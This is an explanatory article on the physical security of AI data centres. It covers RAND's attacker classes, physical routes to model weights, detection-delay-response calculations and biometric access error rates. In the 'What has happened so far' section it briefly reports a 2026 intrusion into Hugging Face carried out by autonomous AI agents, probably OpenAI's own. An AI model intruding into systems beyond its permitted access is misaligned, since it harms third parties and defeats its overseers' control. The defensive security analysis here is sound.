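# Physical security of AI data centres

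## What an AI data centre holds and who might attack it

An AI data centre is a building, or more often a campus of buildings, filled with specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Its physical security is everything that keeps unauthorised people away from those chips and from the power and cooling they depend on, such as fences, locks, guards, door searches and tamper-resistant hardware. Banks and hospitals have long rented space in well-guarded data centres, so most of the security methods are old, but a single site can now hold more of value. The chips are expensive and hard to replace, and the storage contains model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

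In October 2025, Meta announced the financing for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana and put the cost of the buildings, power, cooling and network connections at about $27 billion, excluding the chips. It planned for more than 2,000 megawatts of capacity, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors.

### The parts of a site

An AI data centre draws its power from high-voltage lines that end at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Batteries and generators stand by in case the grid fails. Nearly all of the power turns into heat inside the building, which pumps, pipes and chillers remove. If cooling stops, the chips have to shut down within minutes. Fibre lines carry the site's data in and out through a few underground ducts.

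Inside, staff in a control room watch temperatures, power loads and camera feeds. New equipment arrives at the loading dock, and broken equipment leaves from there, sometimes with data still on its drives. The data halls take up most of the floor and hold long rows of racks, which are metal cabinets about the height of a door, each with dozens of chips. A training cluster is thousands of these chips linked by a fast network and run as one machine to train a model.

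The management network and the model's checkpoints are less visible parts of a data centre, but they matter a good deal to an attacker. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), draws attention to the management network, which operators use to start, stop and update every server remotely. An intruder who takes it over can spread from one machine to the whole cluster. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the half-trained model. Engineers use it to resume training after a crash, but FAI points out that it is also portable.

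### Theft, tampering and destruction

A thief might want the weights, the algorithms behind them or the chips themselves. The weights are the most valuable, because stealing them avoids almost all the cost of developing a model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

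Thieves also have to get what they steal out of the data centre, which gives defenders a second chance to stop them. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so they must leave over a network that defenders can monitor or on a drive that a search can find. Chips are bulky and need a vehicle. Algorithms are harder to protect because a search can't detect what someone has memorised, and RAND notes that a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember.

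In covert tampering, an intruder alters a server, its firmware (the low-level software built into a device) or the data for a training run. Exit searches don't help because the intruder takes nothing away. Operators can defend against tampering by inspecting hardware when it arrives, comparing systems against a known good copy and not leaving one person alone with a machine. The owner may also have little reason to look. Nevo, who led the RAND study, observes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a backdoor planted for use in a future war does the company no harm in peacetime.

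An attacker who wants to destroy the site or shut it down does not need to escape or hide what happened. Often they do not need to enter the data halls either, because the substation and much of the cooling plant stand outside, and in wartime the attack may come from the air. An alarm that sounds when an intruder reaches the racks may leave time to stop a thief carrying heavy equipment, but it is too late to stop an arsonist. To protect against destruction, barriers have to delay attackers before they reach their target, and the operator needs spare equipment or a second site in case the barriers fail.

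These defences can conflict. Storing extra model checkpoints in another building protects against losing them all in a fire, but it also creates more copies to steal. RAND's strictest benchmark puts security well ahead of keeping the service running. It even forbids engineers to plug outside equipment into the isolated network to fix an urgent fault, which makes theft harder but prolongs outages.

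### From trespassers to states

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a matching security level for each. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. The study considered only the theft, copying or mimicry of model weights, so a high security level does not indicate how well a site would withstand an attack on its electrical transformers.

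| Attacker class | Who belongs in it | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who try targets at random | SL1: a system that can likely stop amateurs |
| OC2: professional opportunists | Skilled individuals, and capable groups making a moderate or untargeted effort | SL2: a system that can likely stop most such efforts |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal hacker groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: a system that can likely stop syndicates or insiders |
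| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups | SL4: a system that can likely stop most of these operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations to which the strongest states give priority | SL5: a system that one could plausibly claim would stop most of these operations |

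RAND wrote the scale for hackers, but it also works reasonably well for physical intruders. A curious trespasser or a copper thief is at the lowest level. A burglar who tries several sites for an unlocked door is an opportunist, and a gang that steals chips to order belongs with the syndicates. OC4 is a large step up, by which RAND means states that can mount such operations more than 100 times a year.

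The third class combines insiders with criminals such as ransomware gangs, though the two have little in common. An insider is anyone with legitimate access, including cleaners, contractors and guards as well as engineers. RAND put the two groups together because defending against either costs about the same, but it acknowledges that the measures only partly overlap. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

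The wording for SL5 is weaker than for the other levels ("could plausibly be claimed"), which fits RAND's 2024 judgement that nobody could yet reach it. Nevo says that no existing facility can both make full use of the most advanced AI and defend it against top-priority state operations. RAND's 32 interviewees broadly agreed on the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everybody, while others thought no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. SL1 and SL2 therefore summarise fairly settled practice, while SL4 and SL5 are closer to informed guesses. In countries whose own intelligence services have a history of raiding or hacking organisations within their borders, RAND expects weights to be much harder to protect than its scale suggests.

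### Seven physical routes to the weights

Seven of the 38 attack methods in RAND's catalogue involve unauthorised physical access. The simplest is direct access to a machine, whether by breaking in, talking one's way past reception or having a job that allows entry. At Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London, attackers posed as overnight janitors. The disguise worked because cleaners were allowed into rooms with computers they had no reason to touch. The attackers fitted keystroke recorders to the computers in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.

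The second route is to leave a device, such as a USB stick, where staff will find it and may plug it in out of curiosity. RAND traces the malware that infected the US Department of Defense in 2008 to a USB device in a car park at a base in the Middle East. It considers configuring machines to refuse unknown devices more reliable than a rule against plugging them in. A third route is to target company devices in homes, hotel rooms or airports, where the data centre's fences and guards don't protect them. News outlets reported that somebody was believed to have copied the contents of a laptop belonging to Carlos Gutierrez, then US Secretary of Commerce, during a state trip to China in 2007.

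The fourth route is to evade the locks, alarms and cameras, which are themselves computers. Researchers have used a flaw in a digital lock system to copy hotel master keys, and activists got into the live feeds and video archives of customers of Verkada, a maker of security cameras. The activists did not use that access for a burglary, but they could have used it to find areas the cameras didn't cover. The fifth route is to defeat the chips and modules that guard secret keys even from someone who has the hardware in hand. RAND rates this as difficult but within reach of skilled state actors.

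The last two routes involve force. In an armed break-in at a data facility in Chicago, the attackers incapacitated the guard and stole thousands of dollars' worth of server equipment. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. Military takeover is the extreme case. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the army sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. RAND thinks a state could carry out such an operation fairly easily. The deterrents are the cost and the likely retaliation.

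None of these cases involved the weights of an AI model. RAND collected them to show that the methods work on sensitive targets, but they cannot show how often anyone would use these methods on an AI company. RAND's experts gave widely varying answers about physical attacks but differed little about ordinary hacking. Of more than 20,000 data breaches reported in the United States, almost 12 percent had some physical element. This is only a rough indication of frequency, and RAND warns that the source may define "physical" differently.

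### Why a strong wall does not make up for a weak door

RAND argues that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, because each can lead to the weights on its own. Encryption, for example, protects a stolen drive well but does much less against somebody who can reach the machine. The machine has to unlock the data whenever a legitimate user works with it, and a hidden device can capture the key at that moment. Guards can stop a stranger at the door, but they will let in an engineer who has taken a bribe.

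Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker can try two unrelated routes, each with a 20 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8), or 36 percent. If the operator spends its whole budget on the first route and cuts that route's chance to 1 percent, the total falls only to about 21 percent, because the second route's chance is unchanged. Cutting both to 5 percent would lower the total to just under 10 percent.

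Attackers may also get in through a system that nobody thinks of as sensitive. In the breach of the US retailer Target, which exposed the financial information of 110 million customers, the intruders entered the network through the heating and air-conditioning system. An AI data centre has more cooling equipment than a shop, and attackers could use it in the same way.

### What has happened so far

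The International AI Safety Report 2026 found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. However, RAND has stated that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly. The two leaks were of Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both came from among the people the developer had chosen to give the model to, without a break-in, so whether they count as theft depends on the definition.

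A lack of publicly reported attacks does not prove that states have not attacked AI data centres. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Two incidents in 2026 came closer. In July the model-sharing platform Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from start to finish. OpenAI later found that its own agents were probably responsible, a kind of attacker missing from RAND's table. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

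The other victim was Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for business customers. It discovered a breach on 6 October. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, reported for a Taiwanese news outlet that the company at first said it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. A month later, the company said the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 林 specifies that these included incomplete model weights. The company's investigators blamed a financially motivated criminal group, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Such a group ranks as OC3 on RAND's scale of attackers, well below a state.

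This is the nearest thing to a confirmed theft of model weights since the Safety Report's cut-off, but the models were customers' unfinished ones rather than a leading developer's flagship, and "affected" does not necessarily mean that anyone took a usable copy. The accounts describe stolen credentials and mention no entry into a building. A second intrusion, on 24 October, came through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. According to a statement by the coding company Cursor, a Fireworks customer, reported in the Russian business magazine Инк, the attacker also used credentials from the exposed data to publish a malicious software extension.

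## How barriers, alarms and response time work together

At best, fences and locked doors delay a determined intruder while an alarm summons people who can step in. Engineers who protect nuclear plants call these functions detection, delay and response, and they judge a site by whether the response arrives before the intruder succeeds. Large data centres rely on the same functions, spread over several layers between the property line and the racks.

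### From the property line to the rack

Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) all publicly describe their layers of security. Google's *Protecting the world's data with industry-leading security* describes a first layer of signs and a fence at the property line. These don't detect intruders by themselves and delay them only briefly, but they help the guards later, because anyone who has passed them can't easily claim to be lost.

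The main barrier comes next. Google uses an anti-climb fence, a vehicle crash barrier, patrols and thermal cameras with overlapping views. ServeTheHome, a trade site, describes the crash barrier as strong enough to stop a fully loaded truck. According to Fortune (2015), AWS's outer fence is either crash-rated or backed by Jersey barriers, the concrete blocks that separate lanes on a motorway. Microsoft surrounds its campuses with tall steel and concrete fences and admits everyone through a single controlled access point. A crash barrier keeps a vehicle bomb away from the building and forces intruders to continue on foot with only what they can carry. The fence delays a person on foot only briefly. In a training exercise on guarding nuclear material, Oak Ridge National Laboratory assumes an intruder takes 30 seconds to cross the site perimeter.

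The yard behind the fence is mainly useful for detection. In *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), Sandia National Laboratories, the US government research centre where many of this field's methods originated, describes an "isolation zone" made of two chain-link fences, usually 50 to 100 feet apart, with sensors. Anyone can run across it in seconds, but nobody has an innocent reason to be there. The yard of an AI data centre is harder to watch, because contractors come to service the generators, transformers and cooling equipment there. Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (2007) calls the chance that a guard on patrol or at a fixed post detects an intruder "typically low".

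Most detection at the building shell happens at the doors. AWS's *Perimeter Layer* describes devices that sound an alarm if somebody forces a door or holds it open, and Microsoft's system also brings up live video of the door. The delay depends on how strong the doors and walls are. Oak Ridge's exercise allows 25 seconds to get from the perimeter through the building's door and another 25 to get through the storage room door. The loading dock is a large opening in the shell, so Google isolates it from the rest of the building and requires a guard to be there for every shipment (Wong, 2020, *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center*).

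The lobby is meant to catch people who rely on deception and would never trip a sensor. At some of Google's inner doors, staff swipe a badge and step into a "circle lock", a tube-shaped booth that scans their eyes and admits one verified person at a time. An impostor can get through only if the scanner wrongly accepts them.

Microsoft uses a full-body metal detector to screen everyone entering and leaving the data hall. It also locks the racks and has cameras covering the front and back of each one. AWS's *Data Layer* says the company's servers can warn staff of an attempt to remove data. However, a rack lock adds little delay, and by the time an alarm goes off at the rack, an intruder has already reached the equipment.

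None of these accounts gives a delay in seconds or a guard response time. The companies have a good reason to keep such figures from attackers, but without them a customer cannot tell whether the layers would delay an intruder until guards arrive. Outside audits may not show this either. AWS reports that auditors check more than 2,600 requirements a year, watch camera feeds and examine access devices, but it does not mention a timed break-in test.

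### When an alarm comes too late

Whitehead and colleagues divide detection into several steps. A sensor reacts, the alarm reaches a control room, and an operator decides whether it is real. If the operator mistakes an intruder for a fox or a faulty cable, the site has not detected the intrusion. If the operator believes the alarm, somebody has to tell the responders where to go, and enough of them have to collect their equipment and get there.

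Live video from an alarmed door helps the operator decide faster. AWS's security operations centres, which support on-site teams from elsewhere in the world, can also speed up the decision, but someone nearby still has to go to the fence. Akhundov and Hashimov (2026) argue in *Modeling Information Processes and Deriving Measurable Requirements in Physical Protection System Design* that delays between detection, decision and dispatch limit a design as much as its sensors and barriers do.

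Barriers give responders time only after the intruder is detected. A wall that takes an hour to cut through does not help if nobody notices until the intruder is inside. An alarm does not help either unless the remaining barriers delay the intruder long enough for guards to arrive. The critical detection point is the last place on the intruder's route where an alarm still leaves responders enough time to stop the attack.

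The probability of interruption, P_I, is the chance that responders reach an intruder before the intruder finishes the task. In the simplest version of the model it equals the chance that at least one sensor works at or before the critical detection point. If those sensors detect the intruder with probabilities d₁, d₂ and so on, then

P_I = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…

Responders who arrive in time can still lose. The probability of neutralisation, P_N, is the chance that they stop the intruder once they have arrived, whether by capturing or killing the intruder or making them flee. The effectiveness of the whole system along one route is the product:

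P_E = P_I × P_N

The interruption half of this calculation dates from *EASI* (Bennett, 1977), published at Sandia in a version that ran on a hand-held programmable calculator. Mary Lynn Garcia's textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* explains it in an appendix, *EASI Model*.

Deterrence does not appear in the formula. According to Purvis (2013), in *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed*, Garcia gives it little weight and criticises the habit of installing devices and hoping they put people off. Whitehead and colleagues add that deterrence is almost impossible to measure. A site that nobody has attacked may have good defences or may just not have interested anyone yet.

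### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An intruder who wants to destroy equipment in a data hall must get past a fence, cross a yard, get through an outer door and then move through the building. Responders arrive 300 seconds after the alarm.

| What the intruder has just passed | Delay still ahead | Chance that the sensor there detects the intruder | Can responders arrive in time? |
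|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 420 seconds | 0.8 | Yes |
| Yard | 360 seconds | 0.5 | Yes |
| Outer door | 240 seconds | 0.9 | No |

The critical detection point is the yard sensor. The outer door has the best sensor on the site, but its alarm gives the responders a minute less than they need, so the calculation leaves it out. The probability that the intruder gets past both useful sensors undetected is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the probability of interruption is 0.90. If the responders win 70 percent of the encounters when they arrive in time, the system's effectiveness is 0.90 × 0.7 = 0.63.

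| Change to the site | Interruption | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 90 seconds more delay inside the building | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 90 seconds more delay outside the fence | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Yard sensor improved from 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Outer-door sensor improved from 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Responders arrive in 200 seconds | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Neutralisation raised from 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
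| Responders need 600 seconds | 0 | 0 |

Adding 90 seconds of delay inside the building means intruders need 330 seconds to reach their target after the outer door, so responders alerted by the door's sensor can arrive in time. Adding the same delay outside the fence changes nothing, because no alarm has gone off yet. Bringing the responders closer has the same effect as adding delay inside. At this site, though, responders who win more encounters would help more than either change. Even perfect detection would leave effectiveness at 0.70, because the responders lose three encounters in ten.

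The last row should worry the owner of a remote campus who relies on police from the nearest town, because every alarm comes too late even though the sensors are as good as before. To make even the fence sensor useful again, the owner would have to add more than 180 seconds of delay behind the fence. The US military design handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A* gives the general rule that total delay after the first detection should equal the guards' response time, and recommends placing critical assets deep inside a building, behind as many barriers as possible.

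If the intruder were a thief who needed another 90 seconds to carry a drive out, the outer-door alarm would again come early enough.

Now suppose the intruder attacks the transformers in the yard instead of the data hall. Crossing the yard takes 60 seconds and the damage takes another 60, so an alarm at the fence gives the responders only 120 seconds. The chance that they arrive in time to stop the intruder falls to zero, even though the fence, sensors and guards are the same. Sandia National Laboratories rates a whole site by its weakest route, so on that basis this site scores zero against sabotage.

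To find the weakest route, analysts draw the site as a set of nested areas and list every way through each layer, such as a door, a wall or a gate. A sample facility in Sandia's course has two ways through the first layer, three through each of the next two and two through each of the last two. This gives 72 routes in and, for a thief who may leave by a different route, 72 × 72 = 5,184 round trips. Analysts often find mismatched barriers this way. Whitehead and colleagues describe an expensive vault door that would resist explosives for minutes, set in a wall that someone with hand tools could get through in seconds.

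### The attacker a site plans for

The delay times in the example depend on who is attacking, since a crew with power tools gets through a door faster than a vandal. Designers must therefore choose a design basis threat, which is a description of the attacker the site must be able to stop. It needs more detail than RAND's classes of attacker, and should specify how many attackers there are, what weapons, tools and vehicles they have, and whether an insider is helping them.

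The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has defined a threat in its rules since 1979 and requires nuclear plants to defend against it with "high assurance". In the 1990s, according to Nuclear Engineering International, the threat consisted of three attackers and one insider who supplied information but took no part in the assault. The NRC added a vehicle bomb after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. The attacks of 11 September 2001 involved nearly 20 people in four groups, all willing to die. A plant that fully met the old requirement could still have been unprepared for an attack of that size. World Nuclear News reports that the NRC later revised the threat to include attackers "willing to kill or be killed" and attacks by water and over the internet, but left out attacks from the air.

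Data centre owners mostly have to make this choice themselves. In *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026), John Bekisz of the security consultancy Guidepost says that data centres have long defended against car bombs and smuggled explosives, while missiles have "not been the top priority". Jones wrote the article just after drones had hit several Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The calculations above don't apply to such an attack, because a drone can fly over the barriers.

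Barnett and Wilson, consultants at the British firm Toro Solutions, complain that security reviews often begin with the fences and cameras a site already has. They recommend starting with who might realistically attack the site and why, since one that runs defence workloads attracts different people from one that runs ordinary business software. They also point out that a well-guarded site may depend on a substation or fibre route that is several miles away and far less protected. An analyst who started the nested-area diagram at the fence would leave out that route.

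### Where the model breaks down

A result such as 0.63 looks more precise than it is. Sandia's course requires analysts to use detection and delay values from the site itself, but even good averages can mislead. If the responders in the example take 300 seconds on three nights out of four and 450 on the fourth because they are busy elsewhere, their average is 337.5 seconds. That is still less than the 360 seconds that remain after the yard, so an analyst who used the average would keep the interruption figure of 0.90. But on every fourth night the responders arrive too late and the figure is zero, which lowers the average to 0.675 and effectiveness from 0.63 to 0.47.

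The same Sandia course teaches students to estimate the two probabilities separately and multiply them, but it calls this method "now-discredited" and uses it only because a full simulation is impractical in class. One difficulty is that the two probabilities depend on each other, because the timing of the alarm can affect how many responders arrive before the fight starts and how tired they are.

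Analysts now prefer to simulate whole attacks. *Advancing Nuclear Security* (Pickrell, Abdelhaq and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at the Monticello nuclear plant in Minnesota. Contractors built a computer model of the plant and its guards and ran each attack scenario 250 times, or until the result was statistically stable. In each run, the software determined at random how each event turned out, such as whether a sensor detected the attackers or a shot hit. A run counted as a win for the defenders if the attackers failed to complete their objectives. The results for the plant are secret.

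Pickrell and colleagues lower the score to account for uncertainty. They multiply the share of wins by 1 − 1/(2√n), where n is the number of runs, so 250 wins in 250 runs give 96.8 percent. For sites with fewer than 33 results, usually from live exercises, they calculate (wins + 0.5)/(exercises + 1) and then multiply by the chance of detection. Before that multiplication, ten wins in ten exercises give 95.5 percent, which seems generous for so little evidence.

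A computer model of this kind costs about $250,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of a large campus. Getting the data and validating the model may be harder for a data centre than paying for it. The Monticello simulation used government-controlled data on how often shots hit, and live exercises are still necessary to check the software.

Another weak assumption is that sensors fail independently. Fog can blind two cameras at once, and a tired operator can dismiss alarms from both the fence and the yard. In the worst case in the example, the yard sensor misses every intruder that the fence sensor misses, and the probability of interruption is 0.80 instead of 0.90. People can also misjudge even obvious signs of an attack. Pickrell and colleagues warn that guards within easy earshot of an explosive charge may mistake where the sound came from and not realise that an attack has begun.

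False alarms make such mistakes more likely. One remedy is to sound an alarm only when two different kinds of sensor react within a short time of each other. Two unrelated sensors that each give one nuisance alarm an hour would together give one every 60 hours if both had to react within the same minute, according to the formula in Whitehead and colleagues' manual. However, requiring both to react means that the system misses more intruders. If each sensor independently detects 80 percent of intruders, both will detect only 64 percent, whereas at least one will detect 96 percent.

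Attackers also adapt their tactics. A well-informed intruder loses nothing by moving slowly to avoid the sensors before the critical detection point, and can then rush without worrying about noise. The standard analysis accounts for this only if the analyst uses detection rates for a careful intruder. If care halves both rates in the example, to 0.4 and 0.25, the probability of interruption drops to 0.55.

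Insiders are the hardest case for this kind of analysis. An engineer with a valid badge passes the fence, yard and outer door without setting off an alarm, so the interruption figure for that route starts at zero. Whitehead and colleagues note that an insider may begin at any point along the path, and Sandia's course assesses insiders separately, using worksheets. Google (2024) models attackers who already have legitimate access to the data centre floor. The outer layers do very little to stop these people, so the owner has to depend on measures near the rack, such as cameras, exit searches and a colleague who can raise the alarm.

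### Sites that open before they are finished

The calculation changes again if an operator starts running the first buildings of a campus while the rest are still under construction. Barnett and Wilson note that during construction, more contractors are on site, equipment moves in and out, temporary access arrangements are common, and many more organisations have detailed information about the site. They add that major upgrades to existing sites cause many of the same problems.

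In the worked example, construction crews crossing the yard all day would constantly set off the yard sensor. The operator would probably switch it off, and the probability of interruption would drop to 0.80. If the fence also had an open gate for lorries, the fence sensor would miss anyone who walked through the gate. The first alarm would then come from the outer door, with 240 seconds left and responders 300 seconds away. The probability of interruption on that route would be zero, even though all the locks and cameras in the finished building were working.

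A half-finished extension can share a wall with a working data hall. An intruder inside the extension could go through that wall without passing the lobby or the outer door. Sandia's analysts call such a shortcut a "jump" because it lets an intruder skip the security layers in between.

The operator can treat the working building as a separate site with its own inner fence, gate and sensors, and keep construction crews outside it. An inner fence whose sensor detects 80 percent of intruders would restore the probability of interruption to 0.80 if more than 300 seconds of delay remained behind it. The shared wall would also need a sensor, and it would have to be as strong as the barriers on the other routes. The fences and routes change with each new building, so the operator has to repeat the analysis at every stage.

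## How biometric access control works and how it fails

A badge reader identifies only the badge, so biometric access control adds a check on the person carrying it, usually of their fingerprint, face, iris or palm veins. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends badge and biometric systems for companies that run AI on their own premises, and more than one form of authentication at critical areas, because an attacker can clone a badge. A biometric check stops most strangers using someone else's badge, but it can't stop a malicious employee whom it identifies correctly. An intruder may also be able to avoid the sensor.

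### From enrolment to entry

Suppose a data centre hires a technician. Someone must first establish who she is, usually by checking a passport or driving licence against the employer's records, a step called identity proofing. A scanner then captures several images of, for example, her index finger, and software reduces them to a template, a compact record of features such as the points where a ridge ends or splits. The system stores the template with her name and a list of the doors she may use.

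At a door, an enrolled user presents her card, which identifies her stored template, and puts her finger on the reader. The software makes a new template and calculates a comparison score, which measures how similar the two templates are. They are never identical, because the finger lands at a slightly different angle each time and skin dries out or gets cut. The software therefore accepts any score above a threshold. The system's owner sets this threshold to carry out a policy, according to a primer from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

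If the score is high enough, the door controller, a small computer that operates the lock, confirms that the technician may use this door at this hour and unlocks it. The system logs the time, the door and the result. RAND advises keeping access logs and camera footage for 90 days so that investigators can trace every entry and exit. However, the log only shows who authenticated, so it does not include someone who slipped in behind the technician.

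When an employee leaves the company, the operator has to cancel her card and delete her biometric template. Many controllers keep their own copy of the permissions so that the doors still work when the network is down. A controller that missed the update would still let her in, so the operator needs to confirm that every controller received it.

Changing supplier can mean enrolling everyone again. *Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE)* (Grother, Ngan and Hom, 2025) explains that most templates work only with the software of the developer that created them. The main exception is a standard format for fingerprints. The US government needs this kind of compatibility for its employees' identity cards, and NIST's *Neurotechnology+0117 matcher report* records one product passing the tests. An operator could avoid re-enrolment by keeping the original images, but these are more useful to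 a thief than templates.

### One template or eight hundred

The technician's card allowed the system to compare her with a single template, which is called verification. Some sites do without the card and search the templates of everyone enrolled. This is called identification, and it is more convenient but harder to do well. NIST points out that the algorithm has to give a stranger a low score against every person in the database, and an enrolled person a low score against everyone except herself.

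The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons in which a system rejects the right person, and the false match rate is the share in which it accepts the wrong one. In a hypothetical data centre, 800 authorised people each cross a controlled door 10 times a day, for a total of 8,000 daily crossings. The system has a false non-match rate of 1 percent and a false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

The doors wrongly reject somebody 80 times a day. An impostor with a stolen card has a 0.01 percent chance per try, because the system compares the impostor only with the card's owner. Without cards, the impostor needs to match any one of 800 people, and the chance of that is

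1 − 0.9999^800 ≈ 0.077

or about 7.7 percent, assuming that the 800 comparisons are independent. The sensor and the threshold are the same in both cases.

Identification also makes the log less reliable. Each time the technician crosses, the system also compares her with 799 colleagues. By the same arithmetic, at least one wrong person scores above the threshold on more than 600 of the day's 8,000 crossings. Software can choose the highest score, but that score will sometimes belong to the wrong person.

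If the 80 rejections were spread evenly, each person would have to try again about once every 10 days, which is a minor nuisance. But all 80 could also come from eight people whose fingerprints never scan properly, who would fail all 10 times a day and need another way in.

If failures were independent, allowing a second try would cut the 80 daily rejections to fewer than one, but a finger that was too dry the first time is usually still too dry. A second try also doubles the chance that the impostor with the stolen card gets in, to 0.02 percent.

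Guards get used to wrongful rejections. If one impostor a year tries the door, the scanner wrongly rejects people 29,200 times for every attempted intrusion. After a few months on site, a guard will reasonably assume that the next person rejected is a colleague with dry skin.

### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more staff. The error rates below are also invented, but real systems show the same pattern.

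| Threshold | False non-match rate | Wrongful rejections a day | False match rate | Impostor with a stolen card, per try | Impostor against all 800 templates, per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2% | 16 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 55% |
| Medium | 1% | 80 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 7.7% |
| High | 3% | 240 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.8% |
| Very high | 8% | 640 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.08% |

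Even at the very high setting, an impostor without a card is more likely to get in than one with a stolen card at the medium setting. To bring the impostor's chance under identification down to 0.01 percent, this site would need a false match rate of about 1 in 8 million. Suppliers may have trouble showing that they can reach that rate. Klare (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, argues that public tests should start measuring at 1 in 10 million and below. He works for ROC, a face recognition company whose algorithms would be in those tests.

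Many users pick the threshold to give a particular false match rate (NIST, 2026), but that rate can be hard to achieve. In a test for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that compared selfies with photos on identity documents, most systems had difficulty with thresholds set this way, according to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*.

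An operator can check its match threshold by comparing all the enrolled templates with each other. The example has 319,600 pairs of people, so a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 should produce about 32 matches. If 300 turn up, the threshold is too low. The operator would also learn which colleagues could pass for one another.

In NIST's face recognition results, false matches are more common between people of the same sex and similar age, and between people born in the same region. Rates are also commonly higher for women than for men, and for the oldest and youngest people. The average rate therefore understates the risk from an impostor who steals the card of someone similar. If the rate for such pairs were 10 times the average, the impostor in the example would have a 0.1 percent chance of being accepted.

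### Fingerprints, faces, irises and palm veins

Fingerprint readers are cheap and quick, but they have trouble with worn or dirty fingers, and people leave prints on whatever they touch. Face-recognition cameras need no contact, but photographs of most employees are easy to find, and an attacker can use them to try to fool the camera. An iris scanner photographs the coloured ring of the eye in near-infrared light, so the person has to look into it from roughly the right distance. A palm-vein scanner also uses near-infrared light, which the blood absorbs, so the veins show up as dark lines. Because the vein pattern is under the skin, people don't leave copies of it on the things they touch.

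Face recognition has the most public test results of any biometric. In NIST's tests, the best algorithms miss fewer than 0.1 percent of genuine matches between police mugshots taken a short time apart. More ordinary products do worse. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports a miss rate of 1.08 percent on border photographs for an algorithm that ranked 112th out of more than 350.

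NIST restarted its test of fingerprint searches in 2025 after a 13-year gap. Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations* reports that the supplier Tech5 had a miss rate of 0.1 percent in the first round of results when searching 1.6 million index-finger images. A later entry from Idemia Public Security had a miss rate of 0.03 percent, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale*. NIST (2026) tested an iris recognition algorithm on a database of 500,000 people.

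| Trait | What NIST tested | Misses | False positives allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face, best algorithms | One-to-one, mugshots taken a short time apart | Under 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 comparisons |
| Face, 112th-ranked algorithm | One-to-one, border photographs | 1.08% | 1 in 1,000,000 comparisons |
| Fingerprint, Idemia | Search of 1.6 million index-finger images | 0.03% | 1 in 1,000 searches |
| Iris, both eyes | Search of 500,000 people | 0.51% | 1 in 100 searches |
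| Iris, one eye | Search of 500,000 people | 1.2% | 1 in 100 searches |

The tests differ too much for the table to rank the traits. Each iris search involves 500,000 comparisons, so one false positive in 100 searches is roughly 1 false match in 50 million comparisons, which is stricter than either of the face results. At that rate, an impostor compared against 800 templates would have about a 0.002 percent chance of being falsely matched. The 7.7 percent in the worked example therefore comes from its loose threshold. A small site with a good iris or fingerprint system can reasonably do without cards if its door sensors capture images as good as NIST's.

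NIST's measured error rates may not hold at a data centre door. NIST runs software on stored images, so its results leave out the effects of the scanner, queues and people carrying equipment. Hard hats, safety glasses and low sun through a lobby window can all spoil an image. NIST attributes most of the variation in misses between its sets of photographs to image quality and ageing, which is a reason to re-enrol long-serving staff every few years. Klare finds that mugshot accuracy among the ten best algorithms has barely changed in three years. Over the same period, errors fell by a factor of about 1.3 on photographs from border kiosks, which are more like door-camera images than mugshots are, and by a factor of more than three on faces turned more than 45 degrees from the camera.

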